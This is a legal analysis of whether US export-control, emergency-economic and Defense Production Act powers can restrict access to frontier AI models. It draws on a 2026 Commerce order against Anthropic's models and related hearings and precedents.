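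No public record shows that the agencies had identified frontier models, or Anthropic's in particular, under this section. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it could skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

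The government could argue that the public had a chance to comment in 2018, when Commerce requested comments on emerging technologies and listed AI and machine learning as examples. The statute requires a comment period for the process and does not expressly require a new one for each product. The argument is reasonable, but according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, Commerce proposed no controls in that notice and only sought help with its criteria. It is also hard to see how agencies could have weighed the effects of controlling a model that did not exist until years later.

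According to Akin Gump, Congress wrote the section in place of a proposal to let a government committee review more of American companies' foreign investments, and included public comment in the replacement. ECRA exempts most export decisions from the general law on notice and comment, but that exemption does not cover this requirement, because the requirement is in ECRA itself.

Section 4817 has two other limits that the letter did not address. When Commerce decides how strict a control should be, it must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. Applying the same license requirement to Canada and China does not obviously reflect either factor. Commerce also cannot use section 4817 to control anything protected by section 1702(b), the part of IEEPA that shields "informational materials" such as publications. The Harvard Law Review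 essay describes this protection as a limit on IEEPA that the EAR lack, which is true of the EAR in general but not of controls under section 4817. If a model or its answers are informational materials, which is far from settled, section 4817 could not support the order even after a proper identification.

### Section 744.22 and the rest of the world

Section 744.22 is a sounder basis for the letter because it requires no identification process. BIS created it in a 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*, after Congress directed the executive to control support for foreign military intelligence services. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the section's text, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence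 use.

The use or user must be connected to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or one of a few countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. A military-intelligence end use means work on weapons or other military items that supports an intelligence arm of the armed forces. Using Fable to break into a bank would not clearly meet that definition. The alternative ground, that a covered intelligence organization such as the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, might itself become the user, fits the government's concern better.

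The rule also gives the government some support for going beyond the named countries. It covers their intelligence organizations "wherever located," and the risk of diversion as well as direct sales. A Russian officer could open an account in Paris, or a reseller in Singapore could pass on access. Commerce could argue that these customers can't be reliably separated from ordinary ones online, so every foreign account carries some risk.

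That argument would leave almost nothing outside the rule. BIS may act on "any item" subject to the EAR, but only for "specific" exports, and naming two models does not make every export of them specific. The risk that someone will resell an account also applies to American customers, whom the letter did not cover, and to Anthropic's foreign employees, whom it did. Commerce could have investigated those employees individually, since Anthropic knew who they were. Two weeks later it exempted all of them for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. The speed of that change suggests that the letter's original coverage did not match the risk very closely, though the government may say it had learned more by then.

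The section's licensing rules also fit a worldwide order poorly. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, and applicants must supply everything they know about the military-intelligence use or user. Those rules make sense for a sale that might reach Russian intelligence. But if Anthropic needed a license for a researcher from Britain, BIS would presume denial and ask for information about military intelligence even though none was involved.

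### Kessler's testimony

On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review license applications, but Kessler said BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters.

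Kessler seems to be right about section 744.22, which lets BIS send a notice without consulting anyone. His answer doesn't work for section 4817, which requires several agencies to take part in the identification. He was describing how BIS issued the letter, so in principle the agencies could have identified the models separately and earlier, but the government would then have to produce a record of that identification.

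Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by calling the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, adding that Commerce had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI, another part of the department.

This arrangement is lawful on its face, since one part of Commerce may rely on another's expertise. But CAISI tests what models can do, while section 744.22 requires BIS to judge how likely a foreign military intelligence service is to get hold of the item. A technical report on safeguards would address only part of that question. If BIS made no finding of its own about likely users, its reasons for invoking the rule would look weak, though a classified record could change that assessment.

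### The case for the order and the case against it

Supporters of the order can argue that Anthropic had already given the model to a huge number of people, and that a rule that took months to write would have been useless against a threat that might materialize within days. Mayer Brown doubts much of the letter's reasoning but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of an unacceptable risk a factual basis. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials about foreign intelligence services. Commerce narrowed the order after two weeks and ended it four days later. If a court accepted that hosted access is an export, a temporary order against likely routes to Chinese or Russian intelligence would be easy to defend on these facts.

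Deference would help Commerce less in defending the letter's legal reach. Officials may know better than judges how Russian hackers obtain software, but whether "specific exports" can mean all exports is a question of legal interpretation. A court could accept everything the government says about the danger and still find that Lutnick relied on the wrong provision.

Critics go further and argue that Commerce used export controls to settle a dispute over product safety. While the models were offline, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue so that Fable could go "back into general release." At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the government's voluntary review. The regulatory news service MLex reported that he also called the block part of an effort to create standards for powerful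 models. Section 744.22 mentions none of these aims.

The government could fairly reply that a weak safeguard makes it easier for a hostile service to misuse a model, so repairing the safeguard reduces the risk the rule addresses. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Officials often have more than one reason for an order, and a second motive does not usually make it unlawful if the stated reason is genuine. The statements are more damaging if they show that diversion was only a pretext.

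The other main complaint is selective enforcement. The Cato Institute argued that if the administration was right about the danger, it should have sent letters to other developers too. The R Street Institute noted that Commerce had published no criteria and that the order conflicted with EO 14409's rejection of mandatory licensing. But Commerce may restrict one exporter without restricting all of them, and EO 14409 does not remove powers that ECRA gives. These points matter mainly as evidence of motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, which gives critics some reason to suspect it was a punishment.

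### What better drafting could fix

Better drafting could have fixed most of the problems under section 744.22. Commerce could have limited the requirement to the named countries and to customers with signs of a connection to their intelligence services, such as suspicious payment details or known intermediaries. It could have summarized the evidence, as far as secrecy allowed, and exempted Anthropic's employees, except any it had reason to suspect. Anthropic might still have shut down briefly while it built the checks, but the order would have matched its legal basis much more closely.

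Commerce could also have written a rule for the whole industry. Mayer Brown suggests putting models with certain technical abilities into 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently. With a published entry, every developer could see where the threshold lies, which would address much of the complaint about selective treatment. The entry would not need to rest on military intelligence, so Commerce would have more room to cover many countries. Writing the rule would take longer than sending a letter, but a brief, narrow letter could apply in the meantime.

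Commerce could cure the order's defect under section 4817 only by carrying out the identification process that the section requires or by relying on a different power. Commerce also cannot change what counts as an export by letter, so if hosted access is not an export, no rewording would bring ordinary use of the models under the order.

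## Could the President use emergency economic powers (IEEPA)?

IEEPA would let the government avoid arguing over whether hosted access is an export. The statute gives the President power over dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, whether or not anything crosses a border. Most US economic sanctions rest on it. Commerce did not invoke it in the June 12 letter. IEEPA has two drawbacks as a way to restrict domestic access. An ordinary sale between two Americans involves no foreign interest, and Congress exempted "information" from the President's power in language that may cover much of what a model produces.

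### What the statute requires

IEEPA's opening section in the U.S. Code requires the President to declare a national emergency before using the Act's powers. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States." The President may use the powers only against the declared threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

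Presidents have rarely found it difficult to declare an emergency under IEEPA. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, count 69 such emergencies between 1977 and mid-January 2024, lasting nearly nine years on average. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that favors tighter limits on emergency powers, describes IEEPA as a routine foreign policy tool. A declaration about foreign spies using American models to find software flaws would probably survive a legal challenge.

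The foreign-source condition could still matter, depending on the government's reason for acting. Chinese or Russian military intelligence is a foreign source, even if the model is American. American criminals are not, nor is a model that behaves dangerously on its own. Because the threat need only come in "substantial part" from abroad, an order could rest on mixed reasons, but one that mainly addressed a domestic threat would be open to challenge.

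The next section of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, lets the President regulate or prohibit almost any use or transfer of property, or dealing in it, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in that property. Either the person or the property must also be subject to US jurisdiction. Civil penalties can reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison.

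IEEPA orders routinely restrict Americans. For example, an order can bar a US bank from moving money for a sanctioned Russian. The order is valid because the Russian has an interest in the money, even though the bank is American.

### Why Congress left out domestic transactions

IEEPA's history explains why it is so poorly suited to restricting a sale from San Francisco to Ohio. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which gave the President wartime power over foreign exchange, gold and international credit. The original text exempted credit transactions "to be executed wholly within the United States."

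In March 1933 President Roosevelt cited the Trading With the Enemy Act to close every bank in the country for four days, although the United States was at peace and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. Three days later Congress approved the closure in the Emergency Banking Act, which became law within eight hours of its introduction and amended the earlier act. According to the House Committee on International Relations' *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977), the amendment let Presidents restrict transactions in any national emergency they declared, including the domestic transactions that the law had previously excluded.

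Presidents then used the law for many purposes. In 1941 Roosevelt limited consumer credit by treating shops that sold household goods on installment as banking institutions. In 1968 Johnson restricted American investment abroad under an emergency that Truman had declared over Korea in 1950. By 1977 the committee considered the law "essentially an unlimited grant of authority."

Congress responded with *Public Law 95-223* (1977), which limited the older act to wartime and created IEEPA for other emergencies. The committee wrote that the new powers should cover international economic transactions and exclude authority "to regulate purely domestic transactions or to respond to purely domestic circumstances." It listed control of purely domestic transactions among four wartime powers that IEEPA would not include. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress restored a limited form of another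 of the four, the power to take title to foreign property, but not the domestic power.

IEEPA's history strongly supports critics of a domestic restriction. Congress had once given Presidents emergency power over purely domestic transactions, but after seeing how they used it, left it out of IEEPA. Under Justice Jackson's framework in *Youngstown*, that omission looks closer to a congressional refusal than to silence.

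The government can answer that the words "purely domestic" appear in a committee report, not in the statute, and that Congress copied the phrase about foreign interests unchanged from the old act. It can also cite the Justice Department's *Presidential Power to Regulate Domestic Litigation Involving Iranian Assets* (1980), written during the Iran hostage crisis, which argued for reading IEEPA as broadly as its words and the Constitution allow, with no implied limits. But the opinion also concluded that without property, or a foreign interest in property, "the statute confers no power." So even on the executive's own broad reading, the government has to find a foreign interest in property.

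### The exceptions for communication and information

Even when a foreign interest exists, section 1702(b) bars the President from regulating, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that transfer nothing of value or the import or export of "any information or informational materials." It also exempts donations of items such as food and medicine, and ordinary travel.

Lawyers call the exception for informational materials the Berman Amendment, after Representative Howard Berman. Congress added it in 1988, after the government seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994, Congress extended the protection to any format or medium of transmission.

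The main test came in 2020, when President Trump invoked IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app with more than 100 million American users. The Commerce Department listed five kinds of prohibited transactions, which barred app stores, hosting companies and internet carriers from supporting the app but did not forbid anyone to post or watch videos. The government argued that it was regulating business deals, not information.

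Three TikTok creators sued in Pennsylvania, and on October 30, 2020, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five prohibitions on TikTok. She found the videos "expressive and informative," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021). ASIL Insights (2021), a publication of the American Society of International Law, quotes her as saying that the government's reading of IEEPA ignored Congress's "deliberate insertion of the word 'indirectly.'" She reasoned that a tangential burden on the exchange of information would have been acceptable, but that these prohibitions would have ended it altogether.

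In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same result by asking a different question, which was what the government was trying to control. He read IEEPA to let the executive burden information while pursuing some other goal, but not target information indirectly. He suggested that the government might be able to shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers, but not to stop Russian propaganda. The TikTok prohibitions failed because the government had identified the threats in its own documents as propaganda and the flow of users' text, images and video to China.

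Nichols took this approach from a 1991 appeals court decision about a businessman who wanted to travel to Cuba to buy political posters. The posters were protected, but the court upheld the travel restrictions because their purpose was to deny Cuba hard currency.

A California court also blocked the parallel prohibitions on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. The court relied on the First Amendment, so its ruling does little to clarify IEEPA's exceptions. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the injunctions kept the affected prohibitions on hold while the litigation continued. All of these were preliminary rulings by trial judges, which no other court has to follow.

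### Are a model's answers informational materials?

In the TikTok case the government did not dispute that users' posts were informational materials, but it would surely dispute that a model is. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose firm with Canadian developers, has already raised the informational-materials argument in its complaint, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

The statute's text offers a good argument for protection. A summary of a contract is information in the ordinary sense, and the statute applies regardless of medium. The government could respond by citing a Treasury regulation that denies protection to materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, since a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. Nichols thought this regulation went too far because it permitted all such restrictions whatever their purpose, but he accepted that many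 restrictions on related services would be lawful.

The government has a stronger argument when a frontier model does more than provide information, such as when it breaks into a network for its user. An order aimed at that ability looks more like a measure against the smuggling in Nichols's example than one against the newspaper. The difficulty is that the same subscription also provides informational uses, such as summarizing contracts.

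Under Beetlestone's test, an order barring foreigners from an entire model would probably fail, because it would stop an enormous amount of harmless text from crossing the border. Under Nichols's test, the outcome would depend on the government's stated reasons. The order might survive if officials wrote that they wanted to stop the model from carrying out attacks, but they would be targeting information if they wrote that foreigners must not learn about unpatched software flaws. Limiting the order to autonomous hacking features would improve its chances under either test.

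The government could also try to use the Berman Amendment's exceptions, which cover certain exports that an older export control law restricted and acts that the espionage laws prohibit. Congress repealed that older law in 2018, when it enacted ECRA, but IEEPA still refers to the repealed sections. It is an open question whether ECRA controls now take their place.

Model weights are harder to classify than a model's answers. The Institute for Law & AI considers it unclear whether IEEPA's exceptions cover sending weights abroad. In discussing the First Amendment, it observes that weights tell a computer what to do and that humans cannot read them, and a court might find this persuasive under IEEPA too. But the statute protects information in any format, and its examples include CD ROMs.

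The exception for personal communications, which excludes those that transfer anything of value, gives developers less protection. Nichols held that only value passing between the participants counts, so a platform's profit from carrying messages does not. Paying customers of Anthropic or OpenAI send money to the company whose system writes the reply, so value does pass between the participants. The argument for the exception is stronger for free accounts, if a program's reply is a "personal" communication at all.

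### Emergency orders already on the books

A President who wanted to use IEEPA could build on earlier emergency declarations. Executive Order 13873, of May 2019, declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology, and the TikTok order relied on it. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Executive Order 13873 is a poor basis for the June order against Anthropic, because it targets imports and expects officials to determine which countries or people are adversaries.

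The 2019 order fits a Chinese model much better. If Commerce barred Americans from using a model hosted in China, the foreign interest in the service would be clear. This is the clearest way IEEPA could limit what Americans use at home, though the TikTok rulings would be an obstacle. If Americans had already downloaded the model's weights, the government would also have to argue that the Chinese developer kept some interest in each copy, perhaps through copyright or license terms.

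The emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad, in Executive Order 13694, is closer to the government's worry about Fable. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities, and on January 29, 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry this out. The rule would have required cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign transactions that could lead to the training of a model useful for cyberattacks.

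That proposal covered training a model on rented machines, not using a finished one. Extending it to hosted models would be fairly easy legally, because IEEPA lets the President require "any person" to keep and hand over records about transactions the law covers. A provider cannot find its foreign customers without asking everyone, so Americans would have to identify themselves too. That could, however, spare them another shutdown like the one in June.

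The Institute for Law & AI describes a more ambitious use of IEEPA, requiring American labs to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The requirement would formally apply only to foreign sales, but it could indirectly delay domestic access if a developer that depended on foreign revenue held back its American release until it passed the evaluations.

Treasury has gone furthest in restricting services. Its sanctions on Russia cover certain "cloud-based services," so it already treats remote software as something it can withhold under IEEPA. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that BIS can apply this reading to export controls, which rest on a different statute. It also notes that Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. That seems a minor obstacle, because IEEPA allows the President to act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise," which could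 presumably include an instruction to one company.

### The four cases under IEEPA

Case C, the US firm with developers in Canada, was the easiest for the government under export control law but is much harder under IEEPA. The subscription belongs to an American firm, so the government would have to argue that the Canadian employees have an interest in the service or in the answers they receive. If they do, the Berman Amendment applies directly to the answers, which are going to Canada. Officials would also have to connect Canadian legal software to a declared threat.

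The engineer in Case B is a foreign national wherever she lives. IEEPA refers to a "national" of a foreign country, so on its face it also covers her colleague with a green card, whom export control law treats as a US person. The engineer has an interest in a subscription she buys herself, but only a weak interest in one her employer buys.

The Berman Amendment protects imports and exports of information, but a model's reply sent from a server in Virginia to a user in California is neither. Export control law has a deemed export rule that can treat such a reply to a foreign national as an export, but IEEPA has no equivalent. Read literally, IEEPA therefore protects information sent to a Canadian in Toronto better than information sent to a Canadian in San Jose. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this odd result, and the First Amendment would provide one.

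In Case A, the buyer, the seller and the service are all American. The risk of resale helps the government no more under IEEPA than under export control law. A foreign agent who buys a resold account has an interest in that account, but not in the accounts that nobody resells.

Case D also lacks the foreign interest that IEEPA requires, since neither the excluded security firm nor its favored rival gives the transaction a foreign connection. IEEPA also contains no criteria an official could use to choose between the two firms.

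### When foreigners own part of the developer

Cases A and D might change if foreign investors held, say, 10 percent of the developer. The government could argue that the investors have an interest in the company and therefore in its weights and services. Since the statute covers "any interest," every sale of access would then qualify, including the one in Ohio.

Treasury's sanctions practice does not go that far. Under the Venezuela sanctions in the Code of Federal Regulations, sanctioned people have an interest in all of a company's property if together they own at least half of the company. If they own less than half, OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, says in its guidance that the American company is not blocked. The company must freeze the sanctioned owner's stake and any dividends, but it may be able to keep operating.

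The 50 percent line is not a safe harbor, however. In June 2025 OFAC announced a penalty of almost $216 million against GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture firm that managed investments for the sanctioned Russian businessman Suleiman Kerimov. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing entity was not blocked, because no sanctioned person owned half of it. According to Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, OFAC rejected the opinion because GVA knew that Kerimov still had an interest in the shares. The case helps the government show that a small or hidden stake can count. But the property was Kerimov's investment, and OFAC did not claim power over what the American company sold to its customers.

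If sanctioned people owned a majority of an AI developer, every customer would need permission from Treasury, which could license one American security firm and refuse its rival. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has such owners.

The argument that minority foreign shareholders bring an ordinary developer under IEEPA reaches too far, because nearly every large American company has some foreign shareholder, lender or supplier. If any such connection were enough, IEEPA would cover almost everything these companies sell, and the limit Congress set in 1977 would have no effect. Even in its 1980 opinion, which read IEEPA broadly, the Justice Department looked for a foreign stake in something specific, and it doubted that a simple injury claim against Iran involved "property" in which Iran had an interest.

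A sensible limit on IEEPA would require a foreign interest in the thing being sold and a restriction that addresses the danger that interest creates. If a Chinese state fund had a contractual right to inspect a developer's weights, for example, the President could cancel that right under IEEPA. Closing an Ohio customer's account would not meet this test, because it would not address the danger from the fund.

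The government could object that the second half of this test is not in the statute. Under the statute, an order must deal with the declared threat, but the threat need not come from the person who holds the interest. That is a fair reading of the text, but the government's claim would then rest almost entirely on the words "any interest." After *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, the government would have difficulty persuading a court that those two words let the President control domestic sales.

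## Could the Defense Production Act decide who gets access?

Unlike ECRA and IEEPA, the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the President power over sales between Americans, with no export or foreign interest required. Congress passed it in 1950 to direct the economy during the Korean War. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, which means ordering a supplier to distribute them in a particular way. The DPA's wording comes closest of the three statutes to letting the President decide which Americans get a frontier model. But Congress designed it for shortages, while the government mainly worries about misuse of models such as Mythos 5.

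### The powers expire on December 11, 2026

The Act's main powers are in force in early December 2026, but they end on December 11 unless Congress extends them again. They lapsed on September 30, 2025. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, says that gap covered October and November 2025 and lists an earlier one from October 1990 to August 1991.

Congress has since renewed the powers for a few months at a time. A November 2025 law revived them until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense authorization act then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the report's 2026 update. The latest extension, in a stopgap funding bill called H.R. 6500, moves the date to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according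 to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

Another extension is likely but not certain. On November 30, Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had no funding deal and that senators expected another stopgap lasting into February or March. The last extension was part of a stopgap, so the next one may be too.

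After a lapse, the President could not issue a new allocation order. The law firm Haynes Boone concluded that a lapse stops federal agencies from issuing new priority contracts or adding priority to ordinary ones, while work under existing priority contracts continues. The effect on an allocation order issued before the lapse is less clear. The Act preserves contracts and other obligations "entered into" earlier, but a developer could argue that it did not enter into an order the government imposed on it.

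A few sections of the Act never expire. According to the Congressional Research Service, they include section 4514 of title 50, which bars wage and price controls without Congress's approval, section 4557, which protects companies that comply with orders under the Act, and section 4558, which allows approved agreements among competitors.

The administration uses the Act often, but mostly to spend money. In October 2026, the Energy Department (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which funds production but gives no power over who buys the product. Title I contains the power to command suppliers.

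A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, but narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President could use Title I's priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it still had no Senate companion in August. The new condition would probably not stop a President determined to act on AI, given how easily Presidents have declared emergencies under IEEPA.

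### Priority orders and allocations

Title I gives the President two main powers, both in section 4511 of title 50. The first, the priority power, is to require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense, if the company can perform it, and to perform it before its other work.

The Commerce Department's rules for both powers are in 15 CFR part 700. Under those rules, a priority contract is rated DX or DO, and a supplier fills DX orders first, then DO orders, then everything else. The Pentagon rates its own contracts under authority delegated by Commerce. NDIA, a defense industry association, credits the system with speeding the delivery of body armor and mine-resistant vehicles.

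A priority order requires a supplier to serve one customer first. Other customers may have to wait, but the order does not bar the supplier from serving them, and if there is enough supply for everyone, they are unaffected. The favored customer can be a private company. In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, the federal government invoked the Act to keep natural gas flowing to Pacific Gas and Electric, a private utility.

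The second power is allocation. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, the President may control how suppliers distribute materials, services and facilities, and may set the extent and conditions of that control, as the President considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The text lets the government set terms for distributing a service inside the United States and does not distinguish between citizens and foreigners. Commerce's rules provide for several kinds of allocation order.

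| Order | What it requires | What it could mean for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | The supplier reserves capacity for rated orders that it expects to receive | The developer keeps some of its servers free for power companies |
| Directive | The supplier takes or stops a particular action, such as diverting a product to another use | The developer stops serving customers outside a list |
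| Allotment | A stated maximum quantity may go to a particular use | The developer gives consumer chat no more than a tenth of its server time |

The Act's definition of "national defense" extends well beyond the military to include homeland security and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, whether physical or "cyber-based." Its policy section also mentions protecting domestic critical infrastructure operations under emergency conditions. An order giving hospitals or power companies the first chance to find flaws in their own software would therefore fit well within the Act's purposes.

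Executive Order 13603, of March 2012, divides authority under the Defense Production Act among departments, with Commerce responsible for most goods and services. Before Commerce can act for a program that is neither military nor related to energy, the Secretary of Homeland Security must determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

Commerce's own rules limit its power further. It may allocate only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs, or when using them would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to normal economic activity. It may not ration at the retail level. It must also spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers, without making any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order addressed to Anthropic alone would be hard to reconcile with that last rule, unless Anthropic were the only supplier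 of the capability the government wanted. Commerce could amend these rules but must follow them until it does.

### The limit on controlling the civilian market

Section 4511(b) restricts both powers. According to the text in the U.S. Code, the President may not use them "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without making two findings:

1. The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense.
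2. The government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs for the material without dislocating normal civilian distribution so much that it causes "appreciable hardship."

The statute requires these findings only when the President controls general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's August summary describes them as conditions on any use of Title I. The Pentagon can give a missile contract priority without making either finding.

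Whether an access list controls general distribution depends on how it affects buyers who aren't on it. Reserving a small share of a developer's servers for hospitals would leave most of the market unaffected. Barring everyone outside a list from buying the service would be general control in the ordinary sense. The government could argue that a new model has no general distribution to control before its public release, so an early-access list only affects a private trial. That argument might work for a few weeks before a launch, but it would not have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released to the public when Commerce acted in June.

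If hosted access is a service, the government could make the more ambitious argument that it needs no findings at all. Congress lets the President allocate services as well as materials, but section 4511(b) mentions only materials.

Two things weaken this argument. The Act defines materials to include products, technical information and services "ancillary to" their use, and answering prompts is arguably ancillary to the use of the model. Executive Order 13603 also describes the findings as a condition for controlling the distribution of any material "(including applicable services)," and requires the President to approve them. A President could change the order, but it is awkward for the government because it shows how the executive branch read the limit.

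In June, Commerce treated hosted access as an export of an item, although BIS had long regarded similar services as outside its rules. Under the DPA, the government would do better to call the same access a service. Opponents would certainly point out some tension between these positions, but they aren't contradictory because the two statutes define their terms differently.

### Is a frontier model scarce?

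Unlike steel or surgical masks, a model does not wear out when a customer uses it, and its developer can copy the weights onto as many machines as it likes at almost no cost. This is a serious problem for the first finding.

The government could reply that only one or two companies may have a model with a particular ability, which makes it scarce like a patented drug made in a single factory. But the drug is scarce because the factory can make only so many doses. If a model is scarce only because its developer keeps the weights secret, or because officials asked the developer to delay the release, the government would be using one restriction on access to justify another.

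Computing capacity, by contrast, is limited because every answer uses time on scarce advanced chips. Developers already ration service with usage caps, and capacity could run out if many utilities had to search their software for flaws in the same week. The DPA fits that situation well, and the government could probably make the first finding about capacity with little trouble.

The second finding would take more work. Officials would have to explain why rated orders could not get utilities what they need without causing hardship for other customers. They would need numbers on demand and capacity, and their conclusion could change from month to month as developers add servers. The finding would also justify only a limit that responds to the shortage, so it would not support keeping a customer out when half the machines are idle.

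A shortage of chips would also raise the question of who should receive the order. Cloud companies own or operate many of the machines that run models, and several developers compete for them. An order about chips would more naturally apply to the whole industry than to one developer whose model worries officials.

### Does withholding a dangerous product count as allocating it?

Allocating something usually means dividing it among uses or people. An order that keeps a model from the public because criminals might misuse it doesn't conserve anything, so it looks more like a safety ban than an allocation.

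The government could still argue from the text that the power to allocate "upon such conditions" as the President thinks necessary includes requiring security checks before anyone receives the service. Commerce's rules already let a directive stop production of an item or prohibit the use of selected services, so an allocation order may reduce some uses to nothing. And if widespread access would lead to attacks on the power grid, denying access protects critical infrastructure, which is part of national defense.

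Past prohibitions under the Act were meant to save resources for defense. In October 1950 the government's National Production Authority banned new construction for amusement, such as bowling alleys and racetracks, to save building materials. From July 1951 its Controlled Materials Plan divided the supply of steel, copper and aluminum among federal agencies, which passed on allotments to manufacturers. This far-reaching system for choosing among domestic users is the best historical support for a broad reading of the Act, but it limited civilian uses because defense needed the materials, not because those uses were considered dangerous.

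Congress also weakened the Korean War precedent by changing the law afterward. In 1953 it added the limit on controlling the civilian market and, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, let four titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set price and wage ceilings. The government therefore can't use the DPA to seize a developer's weights, and officials who cite the 1951 allocations have to explain why the 1953 limit doesn't apply to them.

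The 2020 rule on medical equipment came after that limit, so it is a better guide. On March 18, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the conditions in section 4511(b). In April the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued a rule covering certain respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves. Customs officers held export shipments of these goods while FEMA decided whether to return them for domestic use, buy them through a rated order or allow the export.

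That rule shows that a President can make the findings quickly, at least when a shortage is as obvious as the shortage of masks was, and that modern allocation need not resemble the steel quotas of 1951. But the rule allocated supplies between domestic and foreign buyers, not among Americans, and FEMA made exceptions for some manufacturers' established export customers. It would support an order reserving scarce server time for the United States in an emergency, which could hurt the Canadian developers in Case C. It gives much less support to an order favoring one American security firm over another.

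In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Schadlow counts hundreds of uses of the Act since the Korean War, some only loosely related to defense. That history may make judges more tolerant of a new use, but it does not settle whether a rule meant to reduce the number of users is an allocation, and on that point the critics have the better reading. Because the Act's text and past practice both concern supply, a safety rationale alone seems a weak basis for an order under Title I.

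### The February 2026 threat against Anthropic

When the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in February 2026, the dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also threatened to remove Anthropic from the defense supply chain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the two threats contradictory because the Pentagon was treating Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a risk to it.

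The legal strength of the DPA threat depended on what the Pentagon would have ordered. The Pentagon could fairly easily have demanded priority for the version of Claude that Anthropic already sold, on Anthropic's usual terms. An order to remove contractual restrictions would have been more doubtful, because Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order from a customer who won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. The rules also let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that a Claude retrained without its safeguards was such an item.

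The government could have responded that "terms of sale" means matters such as price and delivery, and that a supplier cannot use them to set military policy. It could also have relied on the statute's allocation power, which lets the President impose conditions, instead of its priority power. No court had to decide between these arguments because the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of issuing a DPA order.

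Even a successful order would have done little to restrict domestic access. The military would have received a version of Claude on its own terms, and civilians would have lost service only if the military's use had taken up server time they needed. The threat shows that officials believe the DPA covers frontier models. It also gives critics some evidence that the government might use the Act as leverage in a contract dispute. A court could consider that evidence if a later allocation order singled out the same company.

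### Information demands under section 705

Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the President require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the Act, or for studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

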